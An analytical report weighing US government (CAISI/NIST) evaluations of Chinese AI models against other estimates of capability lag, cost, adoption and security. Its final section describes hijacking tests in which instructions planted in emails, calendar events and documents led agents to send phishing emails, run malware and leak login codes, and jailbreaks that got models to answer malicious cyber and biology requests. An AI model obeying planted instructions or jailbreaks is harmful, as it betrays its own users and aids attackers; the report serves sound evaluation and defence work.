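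The agent tests also limit how much text a model may read and write. On PortBench and CTF-Archive, CAISI allowed the equivalent of a million tokens (pieces of words) per task, counting output in full, new input at 23% and all input at a further 2%. Applying the same limit to every model is fair in one sense, but V4 Pro costs much less per token than the leading American models. A user with a fixed dollar budget could therefore let it work for longer, which might close some of the gap.

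### DeepSeek's claim of parity

DeepSeek published its own results with V4 Pro. According to CAISI's summary, they showed the model to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. This implies a lag of about two months, compared with the eight months CAISI found.

Both results can be true without anyone having faked a score. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on GPQA-Diamond, and its table supports DeepSeek's claim a good deal. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. Without CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. With those three included, Opus 4.6 leads by 199 points, or about three times the odds. DeepSeek's technical report didn't feature any of the three.

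One possible explanation is that V4 Pro learned the public benchmarks during training, by accident or through deliberate practice on similar tasks. It would then do worse on questions it hadn't seen. The software tests seem to fit this, since V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the non-public PortBench.

GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores, however, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. If the drop proves that DeepSeek trained on the test, it also proves that OpenAI did. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from middling ones. V4 Pro's poor score on CTF-Archive supports this explanation, because CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark.

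The other explanation is that DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model does well. This could happen without bad faith, because developers tend to work on the skills they measure and then report those measurements. It accounts for all three weak results, including the public one, so it probably explains more of the difference than memorised answers do. Measuring how much memorisation contributes would require new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones.

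Other Chinese developers have made similar claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and on SWE-Bench Verified it was 12 points behind Opus 4.8.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 12 vision tests and 12 agent tests among the 35, but found none on cybersecurity and no serious test of mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

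### Objections to CAISI's choice of tests

CAISI's choice of benchmarks is open to the same suspicion as DeepSeek's. A centre with an interest in showing an American lead could choose tests on which American models excel. Only two of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro report, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were non-public.

Those two tests also count for more than their number suggests. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in the table and CTF-Archive was the only cyber test, so each counted for a fifth of the total. PortBench shared software engineering with SWE-Bench Verified and counted for a tenth. Going by these nine tests, the three on which V4 Pro did worst made up half of the total weight. Weighting domains equally is an ordinary choice, but someone who treated abstract puzzles as a minor skill would have estimated a shorter lag.

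CAISI replied that it had fixed its benchmarks in advance, but it could still have predicted which tests would show a large gap, because it already knew from the September 2025 evaluation that Chinese models were weakest in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also gave no date for its commitment and no public record that readers could check.

The results are evidence against a rigged selection, since a hostile tester would hardly have kept three mathematics tests on which V4 Pro scored 96% or more. The tests on which it did badly also matter, because companies increasingly use models as agents for long programming tasks, and hacking ability is one of the main reasons for a government to test a model.

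PortBench is harder to defend to outsiders, because CAISI wrote it, ran it and keeps the tasks private. This secrecy protects against memorisation, but readers have to trust CAISI that the tasks are sound. ARC-AGI-2 is better in this respect because an independent foundation, ARC Prize, owns the puzzles. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the GLM-5.2 report, leaving PortBench as the only non-public capability benchmark there.

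Another objection concerns SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, but CAISI still used it in its May and July reports. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recorded in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

The criticism of SWE-Bench Verified is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that CAISI exaggerated the lag. V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 on that benchmark than on PortBench. If CAISI had removed SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro's software score would have depended entirely on PortBench, and the measured lag would probably have grown. Including SWE-Bench Verified would have exaggerated the lag only if American models had benefited more than Chinese ones from seeing its problems in training, and there is no clear evidence of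 that in these scores.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, seems to contradict CAISI more directly. Business Today (2026) quoted the Index's finding that the performance gap between the US and China "has effectively closed". By March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%, a figure Caixin Global (2026) also reported.

A percentage like this can't be compared with a lag in months without knowing the scale behind it. On a rating scale such as CAISI's, the zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's score is 37% lower than GPT-5.5's, but adding 10,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 4%. On a test with a maximum of 100%, a small gap may only mean that both models are near the top. V4 Pro's average on the three mathematics tests is just two points below GPT-5.5's.

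The dates also differ, since the AI Index figure is from March and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. CAISI's finding is compatible with either a small or a large lead in March, so the 2.7% isn't evidence of how many months separate the two countries.

### Estimates from outside CAISI

Several organisations have measured the lag with other tests. UK AISI measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and older closed models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, and also had them attack simulated networks.

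Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the ECI as another application of IRT, but Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark rather than each task. It also estimates how sharply each benchmark distinguishes between models of similar ability, while CAISI's 1PL model assumes this sharpness is the same for every task. The blogger scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag first on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and then on the ECI, estimating the model's ECI score from early results.

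| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four domains | About 6 months, counting from GPT-5.2's release |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months, counting from Opus 4.6's release |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
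| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 from trend lines |

CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the long end of recent estimates, but it is close to Epoch's average for Chinese models and well within Epoch's range. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind, based on outside data. CAISI and UK AISI separately tested GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, and both found it level with Opus 4.6, although UK AISI found a longer lag in simulated network attacks. UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to flatter American companies, so this agreement is some evidence that politics did not distort CAISI's measurements.

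The estimates also differ on whether the gap is narrowing. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since the open models of early and mid-2025, which lagged by 6 to 10 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), Epoch's analysis of general capability, found that the general gap had widened slightly, from the three months estimated in October 2025 to four.

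Part of the spread comes from how each estimate matches Chinese models to American ones. New models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Its lag is five months when measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the nearest stronger model, and more than eight months when measured from GPT-5. Trend lines avoid this choice, but they can hide a sudden advance.

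Epoch AI's own figures imply different lags. Its average gap of four months corresponds to eight points on the index, but it also calculated that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The scores of individual models are also uncertain: the range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

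Artificial Analysis's index shows very short lags because of the benchmarks it uses. According to scaling01, who considers the index more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 turned the size of the lag into a public dispute in July 2026. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held.

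Others thought K3 was a good model that did especially well on benchmarks. The blogger Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The joint assessment by UK AISI and the US CAISI couldn't settle the question, because it covered only cyber capabilities and based K3's combined cyber score on a single benchmark. K3 had probably caught up in some kinds of programming but not in all areas. In September, a Mozilla report again put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

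### What a lag in months leaves out

All of these estimates measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese model is now. Defenders need to know how long Chinese open-weight models will take to match today's best American ones, and that can be a quite different length of time.

In cyber capability, for example, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind, because it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. But two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CTF-Archive, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

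Extending the trend lines on Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's general capability in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai gave somewhat less than nine months. These forecasts assume that progress continues at the same rate, and the range for Z.ai alone is 6.6 to 12.5 months. Still, they suggest that defenders shouldn't treat the lag of four or five months measured on past models as the time they have.

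A lag also does not explain how Chinese developers keep up. One method is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese models that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, the lag depends partly on how easily Chinese companies can use American models, and better American models also help Chinese developers improve theirs.

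How Chinese developers make progress matters for proposals to slow down AI development for safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that governments should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A Chinese developer that relies on its own research could use the pause to catch up, whereas one that relies on distillation would soon have less to copy, and the current lag is compatible with either.

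Tighter controls could also widen the gap while American companies continue at full speed. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as American export controls restrict chip supplies and companies act against distillation.

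## Price and adoption comparisons

A model that trails the American leaders by several months can still win customers if it costs much less. Price therefore affects safety indirectly, because a security flaw can do more harm in a widely used model. In its joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee found that low cost was one of the main reasons American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models, along with the freedom to customise them and performance close to the frontier.

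A model's price and popularity aren't in themselves evidence that it is insecure or dangerous. Both figures also matter to people following the competition between American and Chinese companies, so it helps to check whether an evaluation uses each one to assess risk or to compare the companies.

### Two findings on cost

In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini.

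CAISI's May 2026 result was more favourable to DeepSeek. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven.

These two results don't establish a trend, because the models, tests, prices and methods of summarizing the results all differed. V3.1 may have been cheaper on some benchmarks in 2025, since that result is an average. The 2026 result is a count and a range, so it doesn't show how much a typical user would save.

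Both official statements went further than the evidence. NIST wrote that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but its figure came from a single pair of models. CAISI wrote that V4 Pro costs less than other models of similar capability, also based on one pair. The second claim has better support because CAISI chose the American model that competed best with V4 Pro on cost. It also favours a Chinese company, which is some evidence that CAISI doesn't publish cost results only when they favour American companies.

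### How CAISI calculated the costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. They charge much less for cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and can reuse, such as the earlier steps of a long agent task. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and one model may write three times as much as another to reach the same answer. CAISI therefore estimated the full cost of each completed task.

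NIST's claim about DeepSeek's cost was about the cost of reaching similar performance. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, misread it as a claim about cost per token and complained that NIST had provided no method. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full 2025 report explained why CAISI had compared V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the comparison's limits.

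CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini by filtering out American models that were significantly weaker or cost significantly more per token, but it gave no numerical cut-off for "significantly". The price filter is also poorly suited to comparing the cost of whole tasks. A model with a high price per token may use so few tokens that it completes a task for less, and CAISI would have discarded such a model before measuring it.

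CAISI then counted only the tasks that both models solved, because a model that gave up early would otherwise look cheap. But users also pay for failed attempts. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the model succeeds half the time, each success costs the user 20 cents on average, while CAISI's method records 10. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini had similar success rates, so the omission may affect them about equally, unless one tends to run much longer before it fails. The problem is most serious on the hacking test CTF-Archive, where each model solved only about a third of the tasks. The cost comparison there covers at most about a third of the benchmark, probably the easier part.

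CAISI left two of the nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because its cost method couldn't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because technical problems had affected GPT-5.4 mini's run. Leaving out PortBench may have put V4 Pro at a disadvantage, because an agent rereads a lot of cached text during a long programming task and DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for cached text. Whether V4 Pro would have been cheaper on PortBench depends on how many tokens it needed.

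CAISI used the developers' list prices to calculate costs. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so the model's cost is an estimate of what a customer would have paid DeepSeek for the same work. CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting, and a customer who chose a lower setting might pay less but get worse answers.

### A worked example

These were the prices per million tokens that CAISI used:

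| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tokens of new text and 90,000 tokens of cached text, and writes 20,000 tokens. With V4 Pro, the new input costs 1.74 cents, the cached input 0.13 cents and the output 6.96 cents, about 8.8 cents in all. With GPT-5.4 mini, the three amounts are 0.75, 0.68 and 9 cents, about 10.4 cents in all, so V4 Pro is 15% cheaper.

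Reading a document of 100,000 new tokens and writing a 5,000-token summary costs 19.1 cents with V4 Pro, about twice the 9.8 cents it costs with GPT-5.4 mini.

If both models use the same number of tokens and little of the input is cached, V4 Pro is cheaper roughly when the output is longer than the uncached input. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task, and a different mix of benchmarks could have changed CAISI's count of five out of seven.

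### How quickly the prices changed

CAISI's comparison, published on 1 May, used DeepSeek's undiscounted prices for new input and output. DeepSeek's customers were paying much less at the time. The news site Parameter (2026) had reported in April that DeepSeek was offering a 75% discount on V4 Pro until 5 May. CAISI's price for cached input did include a separate cut that DeepSeek had announced as permanent, so CAISI seems to have consistently ignored temporary offers.

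The rule was reasonable, but it made the result out of date within weeks. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the discount its standard price on 22 May. From 16 August, DeepSeek replaced that price with peak and off-peak rates and introduced an updated V4 Pro (DeepSeek, 2026).

The next table applies the later prices to the same two jobs and adds one outside host. The August rates come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the outside host's rates come from Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

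| Model and price list | Agent task | Document summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, as used by CAISI | 10.4 cents | 9.8 cents |
| V4 Pro, as used by CAISI | 8.8 cents | 19.1 cents |
| V4 Pro, after the 75% cut | 2.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| V4 Pro, August rates, peak | 9.6 cents | 15.2 cents |
| V4 Pro, August rates, off-peak | 4.8 cents | 7.6 cents |
| V4 Pro from Doubleword, real-time | 10.4 cents | 15.2 cents |

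V4 Pro was thus cheaper for both jobs after the May cut, but for only one of them at the August peak rate. DeepSeek's peak hours fall during the working day in China, so American offices mostly pay the lower rate. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80% three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

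### Costs outside the comparison

A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its data to a Chinese provider. Many companies would rather use an outside host or run the model themselves, but CAISI's comparison covers neither option. Doubleword's prices suggest that this omission matters. Its real-time service charges about three times DeepSeek's peak rate for cached input, which is enough to eliminate V4 Pro's cost advantage on the agent task.

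V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, and running it privately takes a server with several data-centre processors. The cost per token depends on how busy the server is. If the server rents for $40 an hour and produces 20 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $2. If a company needs only 2 million tokens an hour, a million cost $20. Self-hosting can therefore be cheap for a large, steady workload and very expensive for an occasional one. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* also lists engineering, monitoring, compliance reviews and the expense of changing models later, which token prices don't include.

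A company's savings also depend on which model it used before. According to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), Lindy, a San Francisco AI start-up with 25 employees, replaced Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model in June 2026 and reported that its costs of running models fell by about 95%. This is compatible with the much smaller differences CAISI found, because Lindy was moving from a premium model to a cheap one. It might have saved much of that money by switching to a small American model instead. CAISI's comparison is useful for choosing between such a model and DeepSeek, if its prices are current.

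### Downloads

NIST reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. The starting point was probably low, because R1 made DeepSeek famous only that month. NIST did not specify whether the figure was a running total, which can only rise, or the rate of new downloads.

CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss at the same age. CAISI concluded that the model had not been widely adopted.

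Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, which weakens that conclusion. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, an automated system may download the same file every day, and a programmer may download a model and never run it. Very large models like K2 Thinking are especially likely to reach users through a host. The House investigation noted that companies can also modify and rename a model, then build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that nobody has a complete picture of how open models are used, since people can run them on any sufficiently powerful computer.

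China's share of downloads depends heavily on what is counted. A Stanford analysis covering August 2024 to August 2025 put Chinese developers at 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads and American ones at 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Another study, which counted only popular new models, put China at 44% and the US at 28%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. By July 2026, Hugging Face's own data showed Chinese models with 41% of the past year's downloads, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua article in Guangming Online.

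Hartford objected that NIST counted local downloads while warning about national security, although a model running on a user's own machine sends nothing to China. He is right about data collection, where the relevant figure would be the number of people using DeepSeek's app and API. But the downloaded weights include the model's own weaknesses, such as obeying an attacker's hidden instructions, so download counts are relevant to those risks.

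### Usage and spending

Marketplace data measure use more directly. OpenRouter customers used 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026. Six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on a Chinese state portal, gives 19 trillion for the three American models in the top nine. Models further down the list accounted for the remaining 80 trillion or so. Even if all of those were American, the Chinese models would still lead by 111 trillion to about 99 trillion.

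Token counts favour cheap models, though. Axios calculated that output costing $25 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost about 28 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, so the same budget buys roughly 89 times as much text. OpenRouter's spending figures differ considerably from its token figures. In software implementation, the largest category of spending, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for 10%.

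OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed almost 400 people in charge of AI at American companies. 凤凰网 reported that 89% of the money these companies spent on open models went to Chinese ones, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi models. But open models made up only 4% of the companies' total spending on models, so Chinese open models received less than 4%.

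Token usage is more informative than revenue for judging exposure to a security flaw, because an agent that reads a company's email is equally easy to attack whether it costs $25 or 28 cents to run. American companies were still far ahead in their home market in spending, which is the better guide to commercial success.

### The claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption

NIST began its September 2025 release by saying that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", then described a rapid rise in the use of DeepSeek's models. Both can be true because a company that starts far behind can grow elevenfold and still be behind.

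Some evidence supports the lag. American companies still had the most downloads on Hugging Face overall, according to *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, an account of the full report republished by MEXC. CAISI's later figures for Kimi K2 Thinking also imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month. But the full report also contained contrary evidence. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The only adoption measure in NIST's list of key findings was the growth in downloads.

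The larger problem is that NIST listed adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings. Having few users is a disadvantage only in commercial competition. It is not a defect in the model, and a security agency would welcome it. Rivalry affected how NIST presented the comparison, even if every download figure was correct.

Later usage data also weakened the claim. Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). None of the three assessments of Chinese models that CAISI published in 2026 included adoption figures.

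## Tests of agent hijacking, jailbreaking and refusals

CAISI examined security and safeguards fairly broadly in two of its five assessments, those of the DeepSeek models in September 2025 and GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The DeepSeek models did very badly. GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks well and others hardly at all, so the two reports don't support a simple generalization about Chinese models.

Hijacking and jailbreaking also have different victims. Hijacking an agent harms the agent's own user, who may unknowingly lose passwords or send fraudulent emails. In a jailbreak, the user wants to do harm, and the victims are usually other people. The hijacking results are therefore most useful to a company that wants an agent to handle its email, while the refusal results are more relevant to an official worried about biological weapons.

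### Planted instructions in a simulated office

In HijackEval, CAISI's current hijacking test, a model works in a simulated office with tools for handling invented emails, calendar events and documents. The testers hide an attacker's instructions in this data and check whether the model carries out the attacker's task, partly or completely. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it does.

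For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used four attacker tasks, three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents) and 31 attacks from public sources. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, the testers tried the attacks on practice scenarios and picked the most successful one. They then measured that attack's success rate on fresh scenarios.

Picking the best attack for each model imitates a real attacker, who has no reason to keep using one that fails. Testing that attack on fresh scenarios keeps luck from inflating its measured success rate. If all 31 attacks had a true success rate of 5% and testers tried each one 20 times, the best would typically succeed three or four times. Reporting that result would put the success rate at 15% or 20%, three or four times too high.

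Public attacks also become less effective over time, because developers can train their models to resist them. CAISI had seen this with an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded version resisted known hijacking attacks significantly better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often once the testers developed new ones specifically for that model.

CAISI automated this step for GLM-5.2 and competing models. Its software devises an attack, tries it on the model and then searches for a stronger one. After each attempt, the testers record the success rate of the best attack so far. If the model is robust, that rate stays low for a long time. CAISI repeated the search five times but used only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, so this evidence is narrower than the evidence from public attacks.

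The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used AgentDojo, a public framework for hijacking tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). The 2026 tests were different, so comparing success rates from the two years can't show whether Chinese models have improved.

### Harmful requests and how CAISI graded the answers

To test safeguards against cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with tasks such as attack planning, sabotage and getting past common defences. Each is a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI made the purpose explicit because much security work is dual-use. Defenders also write attack code, for example, to check whether a flaw is real.

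CAISI sent each request unchanged and then again with a public jailbreak, choosing the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model. Other AI models graded whether each answer complied fully. CAISI also counted how many of the keywords listed as relevant to each question appeared in the answer, because a model may agree to help and then write nothing useful.

The biology test is similar and uses a private set of sensitive questions. The graders scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts as much as a correct one, and a model that rarely refuses can look more dangerous than it is.

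If a model complies with three of thirty requests, its measured rate is 10%, but its rate over all requests of that kind could plausibly be between 2% and 27%. A test this small can distinguish a model that nearly always complies from one that nearly always refuses, but it can't reliably rank two models that both refuse most of the time.

CAISI also measured refusals during long practical work, using ten ExploitBench tasks in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. It counted how many messages the agent got through, up to a limit of 300, before the agent refused to continue or a filter stopped it.

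### DeepSeek in 2025

NIST based its two main security findings on R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

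NIST's release doesn't include the rates behind the figure of 12, so they could be 60% and 5%, or 1.2% and 0.1%. Press accounts of the full report give some of them. Ticong reported that in one task, the original R1 tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and the leading American model sent none.

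If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has about a 75% chance of hijacking a DeepSeek agent, at a success rate of 37% per attempt, and a 12% chance of hijacking an American one, at 4%. But planting instructions in an email takes almost no effort, and after 17 tries the attacker has an even chance against the American models too. DeepSeek's agents were much easier to hijack, but a careful company wouldn't have let either kind read strangers' emails and handle login codes without further protection.

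NIST favoured DeepSeek by using its most secure model for these figures, but put it at a disadvantage in the hijacking figure by comparing it with GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed-weight frontier models. In the full report, CAISI also found that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model. That is a much weaker claim than "12 times", but it is the relevant one for a company deciding which weights to download.

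The gap in jailbreaking remained when CAISI compared only open-weight models. The DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests in biology, hacking and cybercrime, while gpt-oss and the American frontier models helped with only a minority. Ticong gave ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, while NIST gave 94% and 8%. Grading errors could change these figures a little, but they can't explain a difference of more than 80 points.

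FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, has since found the same weakness in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* covered high-risk requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but jailbreaks that needed little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model also worked without any change.

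DeepSeek evidently trained V4 Pro to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals hold only when the requests are plainly worded. A company that typed in a few plainly worded harmful questions would thus wrongly conclude that the model's safeguards were excellent.

Other tests produced much lower figures for DeepSeek. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports a failure rate under jailbreaks of 9.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% for a variant, V3.2-Speciale. Without jailbreaks, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a model's refusals from the fact that DeepSeek made it.

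The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement between the tests. An average over many jailbreaks includes a lot that fail, so it understates what a competent attacker can do by looking up one that works. CAISI's figure of 94% is closer to what that attacker would achieve, which is the greater worry for a model with known public jailbreaks.

### GLM-5.2 in 2026

No public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed-weight ones. CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 under the same conditions, so general improvement in models since 2025 doesn't fully explain GLM-5.2's better result.

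GLM-5.2 also refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a public jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, so counting only how often the model complied would have overestimated how much the jailbreak helped an attacker.

On the ten exploit tasks, however, GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks were practical and had no openly malicious purpose, and the model handled them like any other programming job. CAISI and UK AISI later reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such work either. In UK AISI's own cyber tests of recent open-weight models, safeguards barely hindered the work, and V4 Pro refused only occasionally.

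Ten tasks without a refusal don't prove that GLM-5.2 never refuses. If it refused a quarter of such tasks, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no refusals in ten. But a model with strong safeguards against this kind of work would have refused much more often.

Together, the results suggest that GLM-5.2 learned in training to react more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work. This gives little protection against skilled attackers, who don't need to state their intentions. But stricter refusals would also hinder defenders, just as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 flagged more harmless programming requests. Whether GLM-5.2's behaviour is a fault therefore depends partly on who is using it.

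In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive questions than the other Chinese models did, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks again often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI called GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, the only kind it used in the refusal tests. In the hijacking test, it also looked for attacks tailored to each model. Its experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that a jailbreak designed for GLM-5.2 would work considerably better than the public ones.

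### What the results imply about Chinese models in general

In CAISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight models were less resistant to tailored hijacking attacks than the American closed-weight models, and less likely to refuse sensitive biology questions. However, the GLM-5.2 assessment contradicts the broader claim that Chinese models as a group are easy to hijack with known methods.

People who quote the 2025 figures don't always keep to the narrower claim. In June 2026, *Red Lines*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), repeated in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times as likely as their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. It listed this among its main findings on seven Chinese developers, but the figure came from one model, R1-0528, which was by then a year old. CNAS also argued that risks from Chinese AI should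 be judged in absolute terms, for which the underlying success rates would have been more useful than a ratio to American models.

Five weeks later, CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2, including that no public hijacking attack had worked. This is some evidence that politics didn't determine the measurements, since an agency hostile to Chinese models would hardly want that result. The key findings on CAISI's web page were slightly less generous. There, CAISI stated plainly that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with exploit development and block fewer biology questions than American models do. It wrote that the model "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese models, but left out that the public hijacking attacks had all failed. The narrow scope of the tailored attacks justifies some caution, but a reader of the summary could easily miss the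 model's best result.

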